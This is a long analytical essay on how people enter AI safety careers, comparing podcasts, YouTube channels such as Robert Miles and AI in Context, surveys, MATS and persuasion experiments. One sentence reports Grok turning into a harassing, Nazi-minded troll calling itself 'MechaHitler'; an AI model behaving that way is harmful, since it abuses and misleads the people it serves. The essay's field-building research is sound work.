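Four other shows about AI are well known in the field. On AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan questions safety researchers about their technical work in great detail. It best suits people who do such research or are learning to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has a podcast that covers AI risk for a somewhat broader audience. Nathan Labenz's *The Cognitive Revolution* is for people who want to follow what AI can do, and covers safety as one subject among many. Dwarkesh Patel interviews leading AI researchers and company heads, as well as historians and economists, so his show is the most likely of the four to reach people who weren't looking for anything about AI safety.

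The surveys don't give separate figures for these shows. At most 20 people in the 2024 EA Survey named one of them as their first exposure, because 20 is the total for all podcasts outside the top four. The survey is also a poor way to find their listeners, since an engineer who went straight into safety work after hearing Patel interview a researcher would have no reason to take part.

80,000 Hours has also influenced Patel's show indirectly, through Max Farrens, the show's general manager. If an interview on the show persuades a listener to work on AI safety, they will probably credit Patel, and perhaps the guest, without ever having heard of the 80,000 Hours career guide.

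## YouTube channels

YouTube channels have some of the largest audiences in this field, but the evidence about their effect on careers is some of the weakest. A few people say they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles, whose channel is small by YouTube's standards. By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours' new channel, AI in Context, had more than twice the total watch time of Miles's channel, but it is so new that few of its viewers can have retrained and found a job yet.

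### Robert Miles

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and started out on Computerphile, a popular channel where academics explain computing. Reading Yudkowsky first convinced him to take AI safety seriously, according to Soroush Pour, a podcast host who interviewed him in November 2023. Yudkowsky has therefore indirectly influenced anyone Miles has persuaded, though they may not know it.

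Miles's videos explain technical ideas in some depth. They cover Bostrom's points that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) and would probably seek resources and survival whatever its goal (instrumental convergence), so a viewer can learn the core of *Superintelligence* without reading it. They also cover inner misalignment, where a system trained towards one goal ends up pursuing a different one.

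In late 2023 Miles had 145,000 subscribers, and his most popular video had about 600,000 views. That is modest for YouTube, but much of his audience is on somebody else's channel, Computerphile. In 2025 he reported that people had watched his own channel for 773,130 hours, and estimated that his Computerphile videos on AI had added another 1.6 million, assuming that people watch about a third of a video on average. If that is right, about two-thirds of the time people have spent watching Miles was on Computerphile. Many of those viewers had presumably come for computing in general and, like Sam Harris's listeners, found AI safety without looking for it.

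The Long-Term Future Fund, which passes donors' money to longtermist projects, has supported him since his early years. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $39,000 grant to him for videos on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The fund gave him another $60,000 in 2020.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grants, liked that Miles presents alignment to technical people as a technical problem that belongs to their own profession. He also liked that Miles kept the subject out of politics and tried to interest future researchers, even if that meant a smaller audience. By 2020 the average video on Miles's channel was getting over 100,000 views, up from about 20,000 at the time of the earlier grant. Habryka wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done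 so through Miles.

Habryka based his guess on view counts, and said he was very unsure how much engagement they represented. His guess is also about first exposure, and most people who discover a subject on YouTube don't go to work in it. He thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that time would be harmful, because newcomers might spread poor ideas or make it harder for people to coordinate.

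One reader of the 2020 grant report asked whether the money was well spent, since Miles had released only four videos in a year. Others replied that he had made three more for Computerphile, and that his work that year had drawn about 500,000 views, or 80,000 hours of watch time. They also doubted that the fund could find anyone else who both understood the research and could reliably attract 100,000 viewers. Building such an audience takes years and often fails. The reader was mostly persuaded. Miles says he runs the channel "pretty poorly", because he often abandons a video halfway through if he thinks it won't be the best on its subject.

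The best-known evidence about careers is an informal poll. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) compares the channels by audience and cost. Abramovitch and Austin disagreed about whether to include Dwarkesh Patel's show. To help settle this, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, or who their favourite was. Everyone named Miles first, and nobody named Patel. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. In the original write-up, Abramovitch and Austin wrote only that a few people had such careers "at least partially" because of him, which is probably more accurate, since most people report many influences.

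Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and thought the comparison badly underrated his own channel, objected to the weight put on this poll. He argued that people think of Miles first mainly because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who show their face. Abramovitch replied that Miles's prominence was surprising given his view counts, and that the three careers were a reason to rate his audience even more highly.

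Trazzi's explanation accounts well for why everybody named Miles first, but it gives less reason to discount the three careers. Being early may even have made Miles harder to replace, since in 2017 there were hardly any other videos for people who would only have learned about AI safety that way. They might still have come across Yudkowsky's essays, as Miles had.

The poll is harder to reconcile with the surveys. Three people in 50 is 6%, which would be about 20 of the 329 people in the funder's 2023 survey, yet neither Miles nor any other YouTuber is among the common answers there. Part of the gap must come from the questions. Abramovitch asked about YouTubers, which would remind people of videos they had liked, while the funder asked about influences without prompting for YouTubers. Abramovitch also didn't describe how he chose his 50 people, and he may have known some of Miles's keenest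 viewers.

In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles said that many viewers enjoyed his videos and would have liked to do more, but had no obvious next step and went on with their lives. So he set up a Discord server, at first for about 100 people who supported him financially. In effect, he was trying to give viewers someone to argue with, as Hanna had in Jonas. A bot called Stampy copied in questions from his YouTube comments, members drafted answers, and the bot posted those that enough members had approved. Some members also started projects together.

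### AI in Context

In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours decided to start a video programme after its marketing team had some success with videos about pressing problems. Chana Messinger began running it in early 2025, with Aric Floyd, a former actor, as host. In their launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd promised long and short videos about the risks of transformative AI "and what people can do about them".

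In the first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, Floyd spends 34 minutes telling the story of the AI 2027 scenario. The second, released in October 2025, is about the day Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, turned from a fairly neutral commentator into what the team's launch post, *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi*, describes as a sexually harassing, Nazi-minded troll that called itself "MechaHitler".

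The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, gave these results:

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
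| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |

She dated the view counts December 2024, before either video existed, and must have meant December 2025. 80,000 Hours reported over three million views for the MechaHitler video in its update for late 2025, probably because it counted a little later. By March 2026 the AI 2027 video had passed ten million views.

After the first video's success, Messinger warned that "we should expect a lot of regression to the mean". The second video got under a third as many views, but that was still at least 50 times the number the team had originally hoped the first would get.

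80,000 Hours sent the AI 2027 video to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, so many of the earliest viewers already knew the organisation. YouTube then recommended it to strangers, who clicked on it more often than the first viewers had. Only 4% of the video's traffic, and 1.1% of the MechaHitler video's, came from outside YouTube, so links shared between friends directly accounted for little of the audience. Messinger thinks viewers are much less likely than readers of the website to be the kind of people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, but also less likely to have found the organisation without the video. If she is right, a smaller share of viewers than readers will change career, but those who do will be more likely to have done so because of the video.

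Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everybody. Many people commented that they had subscribed because of him, but Messinger could see no obvious bump in subscriptions or views. Both accounts could be accurate, since a few hundred new subscribers would barely show on a graph that was already climbing by thousands. But anyone relying only on the comments would probably have overestimated Green's effect.

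### What viewers did next

Viewers watched 29% of the AI 2027 video on average, so at most 29% of its 8.9 million views can have reached the end, and the true share is probably a good deal lower. The suggestions about what to do, including a pointer to 80,000 Hours, come at the end, so most views stopped before any mention of a career.

Some people who did finish it were unsure what to do. In the comments on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one viewer described feeling dread and thinking "there's nothing I can do". The viewer also pointed out that YouTube's audience is young, and that many college students would graduate after 2027. This is a problem for a video meant to lead people into careers, since a student may reasonably conclude from a story about 2027 that there isn't time.

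At the end of 2025, Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do, and that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. A reader who works on animal advocacy, where many people call for more documentaries without clear evidence that they help, asked what the team was evaluating for. Messinger agreed that it had no final measure and didn't know how much impact it was having. She called this "the biggest open question for our team right now" and hoped to have an answer within a quarter or two. In an earlier comment, she had explained that the team wasn't yet concentrating on a particular audience because it first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos.

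Another reader of the retrospective criticised the content of the AI 2027 video, arguing that it left out important caveats. By this account, the scenario depends crucially on its authors' guesses, and critics say that their modelling choices largely determine the dates it gives, whatever data they use. The forecast also relies on a graph from the testing organisation METR showing how long a task AI systems can complete, and several writers have criticised the methods behind it. The reader thought the video implied that most experts agree with the scenario, whereas 76% of the experts in a 2025 survey thought that existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* introduces the video as a scenario "experts think could unfold", which is true of some experts, but people could easily take it to mean most of them.

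The expert survey is weak evidence against the scenario, because AI has advanced very quickly since the survey was done. But the complaint about caveats would hold even if the scenario turned out to be roughly right, because someone deciding whether to leave a degree or a job ought to know how much of the forecast is judgement. Matt Reardon also criticised the video for telling a story without making an argument, and thought the MechaHitler video did better.

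The team's third long video, released in March 2026, partly addresses this by covering Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) explained that the first two had been "circling around the central message", and that they wanted to go through at least one whole argument for expecting people to lose control of AI. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours and also spoke to people with a range of views on the book, including Dean Ball, formerly Donald Trump's senior AI adviser. In the video, Floyd says where he and his colleagues disagree with the book. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), he found the book compelling and felt more worried at the end than when he started.

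This addresses Reardon's point better than it addresses the complaint about caveats, because anyone who finds the AI 2027 video still sees the original. The team also tried harder to make the next steps clear, with a web page that offers viewers more background, ways to build skills, or a list of opportunities, depending on what they need. One commenter wanted the page to include things people could do without working in AI safety, such as donating. Another, Jacob Peacock, praised the story but asked who the intended audience was, because he thought the video might be too technical for the general public. The announcement included view counts for the earlier videos but no information on whether anyone had changed career.

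### Rational Animations, Species and others

Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had the most views of the channels that Abramovitch and Austin compared, and also spent the most, almost $4.4 million. Yet nobody in Abramovitch's poll named it first. Trazzi's point about faces may partly explain this. People who watch Miles for an hour know who he is, but people who enjoy a cartoon about AI may forget who made it. If so, a poll that asks for names will favour presenters over animators even when both have influenced the same number of careers.

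Drew Spartz tells documentary-style stories about AI risk on his channel, Species, and earns money from the videos. By September 2025 he had put about a year of work into it. He was one of the few creators to give Abramovitch and Austin his raw audience data, which showed that people watched about a third of each video. That is close to the figures for AI in Context, so it seems normal that people watched only part of its AI 2027 video. Spartz's data don't show what his viewers went on to do.

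Siliconversations explains AI risk with simple cartoons, and its creator was one of several people Messinger thanked for advice. Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio, is much larger, with over 20 million subscribers to its English channel. Open Philanthropy has funded some of its work. Most of its videos are about science in general, so it can reach people who would never choose a channel about AI safety, including many who are still at school. A viewer who watched a video at that age and later went into the field would have had years to meet other influences, and might well have forgotten the video.

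No survey gives separate career figures for any of these channels. In the 2024 EA Survey, videos other than TED talks introduced only about 35 respondents to effective altruism. Sam Harris's podcast alone introduced about twice as many.

In March 2026, Messinger and Floyd said that Mithuna Yoganathan, who already had a YouTube channel about physics, was starting to make videos on AI safety. They also said that the Frame Fellowship was supporting a group of content creators.

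### French and Polish channels

When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2020 where they had first heard of effective altruism, 17 of those who chose "other" wrote in something about YouTube. At least 11 of the 17 had first heard of it through a channel that isn't in English. Nine named two French channels, Mr. Phi (on philosophy) and Science4All (on mathematics and science), and two named a Polish channel, Everyday Hero.

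These numbers are tiny for a question that 1,912 people answered, and they cover only those who chose "other". Still, at most six of these answers were about a video in English on the movement's ideas, although millions of people could have watched one. English speakers also had the podcasts, the books and 80,000 Hours' website, each of which had its own option on the questionnaire or fitted a listed one. A popular philosophy channel may have been one of the few places where a French student in 2018 could hear about effective altruism, so it could have made more difference per viewer than an English channel of the same size.

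The 11 are also probably an undercount, because people who follow the movement mainly in French or Polish are less likely to fill in a long questionnaire in English. But the questions were about effective altruism, and nobody recorded how many of the 11 went on to work on AI. A commenter on the launch of AI in Context asked 80,000 Hours to consider channels in other languages. The 2020 answers are a modest reason to do so, at least where viewers would already have a group or course to join.

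### Why so few established people name a video

Much of the viewing is very recent. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that people had already spent more than twice as long with its content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. If Miles's estimate for Computerphile is right, people had spent about 4.2 million hours watching him or the first two AI in Context videos by the end of 2025. At least 43% of that time was in the last six months of the year, long after the funder's 2023 survey.

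Miles is missing too, and recent viewing can't explain that, since he had been making videos for years by then. One possible reason, which he gave in Clearer Thinking's interview, is that people tend to name the most prestigious source they think they can get away with. Someone who learned an idea from a video or a thread of tweets will say it comes from a book, even if they have never read it. He therefore thought YouTube was more influential than it looks. If he is right, some of the credit that *Superintelligence* gets in surveys belongs to people who explained it on video.

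That is plausible, and Miles admits to doing it himself, but he was talking about what people say in conversation. They may be more honest on a questionnaire that no one they know will read. Miles also has an obvious reason to like the theory. A researcher could test it by asking people who credit a book how much of it they read and where they first heard its argument.

The design of the surveys also leads them to undercount video. As with the podcast, people who found 80,000 Hours through AI in Context may tick only the organisation's name in the EA Survey. That survey also misses people with no interest in effective altruism, probably including many of the programmers in Miles's audience.

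Established people may also not name videos because videos rarely change careers. Audience figures can't rule this out, because views, likes and comments could be the same at very different success rates. With audiences this large, even a very low rate could matter a great deal. If one view in 100,000 of the AI 2027 video led to a career in AI safety, the 8.9 million views would produce 89 people, more than a quarter of the number who answered the funder's 2023 survey. If the rate were one in ten million, they would probably produce one person or none.

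## What AI safety researchers say drew them in, and tests of what persuades

Most of the surveys so far covered effective altruists or longtermists in general, many of whom work on something other than AI. A few smaller studies asked AI safety researchers, or people trying to join them, what they had read and what had helped. Other studies tested whether showing people an argument about AI risk changed their minds.

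### Eleven career paths

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that supports AI safety work, interviewed eleven people for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, asking how they got into the field and which skills they needed. Three named *Superintelligence* as particularly influential on their decision to work on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours' writing. One interviewee, Scott Emmons, seems to have named both, so the six mentions come from at most five people.

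Nonlinear warns that the eleven are not a random sample and that survivorship bias matters. Even in a random sample, three out of eleven would be compatible with anything from about 6% to 61% of the field. All eleven knew effective altruism or the rationality community around LessWrong, so the study leaves out anyone who came to AI safety without encountering either. Most had a doctorate, were working on one or had dropped out of one. A commenter who had surveyed Anthropic's technical staff found that nobody had a doctorate in machine learning at the time.

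The summaries of individual paths are more informative than the counts, though they are in the interviewer's words. Alex Turner read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at college in 2016 and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a year later, while doing a doctorate in AI. *Superintelligence* convinced him that safety was a big problem. He then taught himself a lot of mathematics, got to know safety researchers, won an internship at a Berkeley research centre in 2018, and changed both his topic and his supervisor. Stephen Casper switched from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading the same book, but he had been interested in effective altruism since high school and belonged to his university's group.

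Ondrej Bajgar's path was less direct. Tim Urban's essay on Wait But Why convinced him that AI would be enormously important, so he studied machine learning, though not safety, and took a job at IBM Watson. He became worried only gradually, at the big AI conferences he attended for work, where he saw the field moving fast with little attention to long-term effects. Ethan Perez was looking for an impactful way to use his mathematics when he found that 80,000 Hours suggested machine learning research. He moved towards safety during his doctorate, particularly after reading a technical paper, "AI Safety via Debate".

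Three of the summaries, including Turner's, mention Yudkowsky's writing, as many as mention *Superintelligence*. The other two are about Ramana Kumar, who came across the idea of AI alignment in the Sequences and later joined DeepMind's safety team, and Justin Shovelain, who was reading Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list around 2003. Yudkowsky's writings also convinced Robert Miles. Pour says that many of the people Miles has taught now work in advocacy, policy or research, but gives no number.

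Nonlinear also points out that *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on the subject when these people were becoming interested. Some of the credit it gets may reflect how few alternatives there were. Nonlinear suggests that *Human Compatible* or Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* might be better to recommend now.

### Three people who all named *Superintelligence*

*How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a long personal essay from 2022 by Ada, a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in computer science. She helped run the country's effective altruism group and liked the movement, but could not understand why so many of her friends were worried about AI.

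Ada borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library in 2019 but soon gave up. She finished it in 2021 and told friends that parts were so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". A proposal that involved guessing the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse particularly put her off. She much preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and credits it with persuading her that AI safety "is not some random nonsense", though she still thought it was a long way from any method she knew. A friend who researched algorithms read both books at her suggestion. He found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts" and Russell sensible, but still decided to stay out of AI safety.

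When she asked the convinced people around her what they had read beforehand, they usually said they had always known AI was important and had started reading for that reason. This makes surveys of influential books hard to interpret, because a person already inclined to believe the argument may credit the first book that explained it, when the next one would probably have convinced them too.

Ada then joined an online course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and used its chat server to look for people who had worked in machine learning before AI safety. Three people with that background told her what had convinced them. They had first heard of the subject in different places, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. This surprised her, and she wondered whether the book might be a good introduction after all.

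Ada had contacted five people, one of whom never replied. After she published the essay, another of them commented that they had not mentioned *Superintelligence*. Ada explained that she had left them out because they had become interested in AI safety before learning machine learning. The commenter did have some academic background in AI, and had read the book and liked it. Ada replied that if she had known this, she could have counted them as a fourth person, unless the book hadn't really influenced them.

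Her criterion was reasonable, and she had chosen it before she saw the answers. But with so few people, one decision about whom to count matters a great deal. Suppose half of all such people would name the book. The chance that three out of three would do so is

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

while the chance that at least three out of four would is about 31%. The same messages look fairly striking if the fourth person is left out and quite ordinary if they are included. If Ada had counted the commenter as a fourth person influenced by the book, she would have been treating someone's good opinion of a book as evidence that it had changed their mind.

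The three answers show that *Superintelligence* can persuade people who already know machine learning, which Ada had reason to doubt. They can't show how often it does, because she looked for them on a course that people take when they are already interested. Ada and her friend also had technical backgrounds and read the whole book, but were not persuaded. Including them, the book persuaded three of five readers, and the friend would never have appeared on the course's chat server.

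Ada also describes an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that convinced her she needed a doctorate from a particular group at a top university to work in AI safety. She was a little sad and rather relieved. A computer science student in her own group took the same passage to mean that a motivated person doesn't need a doctorate.

### What people found useful

In June and July 2022 Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, ran a survey on resources for learning about AI alignment. He wanted to learn how useful his podcast was without people knowing he was asking, so he had others promote the survey. The LessWrong announcement, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), mentions only an "external collaborator" working with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

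Respondents ticked every resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on, then rated its usefulness from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Filan got usable ratings from 99 people. He lost others to a programming error that garbled the answers of anyone who went back to change a rating. Most respondents were interested in alignment research or trying to move into it, and 30 of the 139 people who described themselves were already paid to do it.

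Filan reported the average and the sum of each resource's ratings. Dividing the sum by the average gives roughly the number of people who had used the resource.

| Resource | Average rating | Total | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | 2.6 | 167 | 64 |
| *Superintelligence* | 2.6 | 166 | 64 |
| Robert Miles's videos | 2.7 | 131 | 49 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 107 | 35 |
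| AXRP | 2.6 | 59 | 23 |

The podcast and the book had the highest totals because nearly two-thirds of respondents had used them. Conversations with researchers at conferences got higher average ratings, but only about half as many respondents had had them. AI Safety Camp, where participants work on research projects together, had the highest average (3.4), and AGI Safety Fundamentals got 3.0, but at most about 28 people could have rated either. The larger surveys found a similar pattern for media and personal contact. People who travel to a conference to talk to alignment researchers are probably keener than the average podcast listener, which may explain part of the gap in ratings.

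Filan also asked how likely people would be to recommend each resource to a friend new to the field. Professional alignment researchers put AGI Safety Fundamentals first (3.7 out of 4), then Miles's videos (3.4), *The Alignment Problem* (3.2) and the 80,000 Hours Podcast (3.1). *Superintelligence* was not in their top five, although it had the third-highest total for usefulness among the same group. The professionals gave AXRP 1.9 for beginners and 3.3 for fellow researchers, which disappointed Filan, who had hoped the podcast would help people enter the field.

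The professional group was tiny, and only about nine of its members could have rated conversations, so small differences in its rankings mean little. The survey also asked what was useful, and people can find a resource very useful after they have already decided to join the field. Filan did not ask about careers, but newcomers were as ready as professionals to recommend Miles's videos to beginners, which fits Miles's strong result in Abramovitch's informal poll.

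### How people reach training programmes

Training programmes could supply better evidence, because people apply to them before anyone knows who will succeed. The research training programme MATS advertised its summer 2023 cohort on Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, among other places, and expected the average quality of applicants to fall a little as a result. While applications were still open, it reported that it had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources.

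Yet Miles's audience does respond to easier requests. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, ran a survey asking anyone interested in AI safety what they needed. At least 120 people answered one of the questions. In the discussion of *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organiser estimated from the timing of the responses that half had come from Miles's audience. This referral bias would have favoured Miles if the survey had asked which YouTuber mattered most. The organiser also recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed but that they didn't know about. This fits Miles's impression of his viewers.

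In the same discussion, the organisers of a series of weekend research events offered to privately share the results of a survey that asked 70 people, in the organisers' summary, "what converted you". That question is nearly ideal, but people who attend such events have already taken a big step towards the field.

The Existential Risk Alliance, which runs a summer research fellowship, received 631 applications for one round, nearly half of them for AI governance or technical AI safety. Applicants had most often heard about the fellowship through personal connections and effective altruism sources. Among the 31 people accepted, the share from each source was roughly the same as among all applicants. So there is no sign that people who heard from a friend were better candidates than other applicants, though with 31 places only a large difference would have been visible. These figures cover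 only how people heard about the fellowship, so they could miss earlier influences. Someone who learned of it from a friend in 2023 might have been listening to podcasts about AI since 2019.

The alliance decided not to ask applicants what they would do that summer if rejected, because the question would give them a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. Any organisation that tries to measure its counterfactual influence by asking applicants has the same problem.

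MATS is now much larger, with about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026). According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the application asked which courses, programmes and organisations people had been involved with and how long they had engaged with AI safety. Hanna could have listed her eight-week course, but not the podcast or *The Precipice*. MATS found that its list of courses and organisations probably didn't help much in choosing people, and is considering questions that capture more depth.

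If MATS added one question asking applicants what first interested them in AI safety, it would get more answers from one cohort than the 2024 EA Survey received, including answers from people it rejected. MATS would have to hide the answers from the people judging applications, or applicants would name whichever book they thought sounded most serious.

The strongest references for getting selected came from people at AI safety organisations. Someone who has only read books and watched videos is unlikely to have such a reference. So media can make a person want to apply, but being chosen often depends on having met people in the field.

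MATS reported that 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total, answered a survey in 2024, and that 78% of those respondents were doing alignment research in a job, as interns or independently. No publisher could produce such a figure for a book's readers. A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS treats these results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

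Programmes also recommend the media that people later credit in surveys. MATS, for example, recommends the 80,000 Hours career guide and podcast to applicants, so an alumnus who says the podcast was important may have started listening because of MATS.

### Which readings machine-learning researchers liked

A researcher who wants to include people who were not persuaded by what they read has to choose the readers first. Vael Gates did this with Collin Burns in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). Gates, who was also one of the eleven people Nonlinear interviewed, picked authors at random from three major machine-learning conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight short introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

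A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked first on all three questions. A talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, came next. Essays and talks that effective altruists tend to admire did worst, including a piece by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. The readers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence and more material from AI researchers.

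The exact ranking is uncertain. Steinhardt's average for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* calculated that a gap that size would arise by chance about 29% of the time. That calculation assumes that different people rated each piece, but the same people rated both, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, which may also have affected the scores. Participants could also see who had written each piece, including that one of the talks was by the person running the study.

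A bigger problem is that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk. On LessWrong, one reader pointed out that an article that never mentioned AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt and "go on with their career unaffected", but would come away from Gates's talk knowing that alignment was a real field with serious arguments behind it. A third thought a gentle introduction might still work slowly, by getting people to think about the subject until they were readier for the stronger claims. Gates agreed that the pieces differed in content as well as style, and said there was no data on what researchers thought afterwards. Several commenters wanted the study to ask how much each piece had changed people's minds.

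### Before and after an argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether a short reading changes experts' views on AI risk. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as whether people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages argued that advanced technology was dangerous. These were by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that left out existential risk.

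Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four, but it did not change their answers much more than the others. Field suggests, perhaps rightly, that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each passage, and each spent under five minutes on it. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect, and a few pages by Russell are a poor test of how persuasive a whole book by him might be.

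Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less, and suggests that some of them are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. It is just as plausible that their scepticism came first, since people who find the subject silly don't read about it. Ada read two books and took a course without being convinced, which makes her a counterexample to Field's explanation.

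Short arguments also change the general public's views only a little. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, showed Americans one of eleven short arguments and asked them before and after how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something similar. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

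One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. It did badly at raising their estimates, so the real arguments may have had some effect, but the dummy's high rating is a reason to be wary of studies that only ask whether people found something compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

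In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of extinction risk while 7 raised them. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that some people may have moved towards the experts' view, since the text cited expert estimates such as 5% and the median participant had started at 11%.

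The largest change came from a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares how 89 people answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

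The average answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

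The study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, against about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt pressure to give higher answers afterward. Ada describes something similar in her discussions with enthusiasts, where she slipped into a "me but AI safety compatible" mode and sounded far more convinced than she was. Anonymity reduces this pressure, but people can also want to agree with a speaker they have just enjoyed.

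### From a changed opinion to a changed career

None of these studies checked whether opinions were still different a week later. The best evidence on lasting change comes from Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers at length about risks from advanced AI in February and March 2022 and went back to them five or six months later. In the follow-up, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. The researchers were describing their own changes to the person who had interviewed them, so the true figures could well be lower.

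Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, find a specific research question or have some incentive to switch. Others accepted that the problem might matter but had their own research to do, or thought someone else was better placed to solve it.

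Someone who has been persuaded also has to be free to act. Thirteen of the 89 people in the Harvard study were retired, and only four were undergraduates. A retired lawyer who leaves the talk at 70% instead of 50% may write to a politician or give money, but is unlikely to retrain as a researcher. Students might be more likely to retrain, but the study included too few of them to test this.

A work can also change someone's career without changing their opinion about risk. Perez already wanted to do something useful when 80,000 Hours pointed him to machine learning, and his interest in safety came later. A survey of his views on extinction before and after he read the website might have found no effect, even though his choice of subject later led him into the field.

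An experiment would also have to be very large to detect the rare person who changes career. Suppose Soares's talk leads one listener in 500 to go into AI safety. The chance that a group of 89 would contain even one such person is

$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{89} \approx 16\%$$

so a study that size would most likely find nobody, even if the researchers followed everyone for years. To expect ten such people, they would need 5,000 listeners, plus a similar number who hadn't heard the talk, to see how many would have gone into the field anyway. By comparison, the Harvard event had about 180 people in the room.

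## Who each route reaches and whom it puts off

Podcasts and student groups tend to attract different people, so they could affect AI safety differently even if they brought the same number of people into the field. In the 2024 EA Survey, men were almost twice as likely as women to have first heard of effective altruism on a podcast, while women were much more likely to have heard of it from someone they knew. White respondents were about three times as likely as other respondents to have first heard of it on a podcast.

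| First heard through | Men | Women | White respondents | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 15.2% | 25.5% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| 80,000 Hours | 14.3% | 19.5% | 13.4% | 22.4% |
| Local or university group | 7.2% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 11.6% |
| Podcast | 8.3% | 4.4% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| GiveWell | 4.9% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

About 69% of respondents were men and 26% were women. Given those shares, men outnumbered women by about three to two even among people who came through personal contact, and by about five to one among those who came through a podcast. By the same calculation, roughly nine in ten podcast recruits were White, compared with under two-thirds of those who came through 80,000 Hours.

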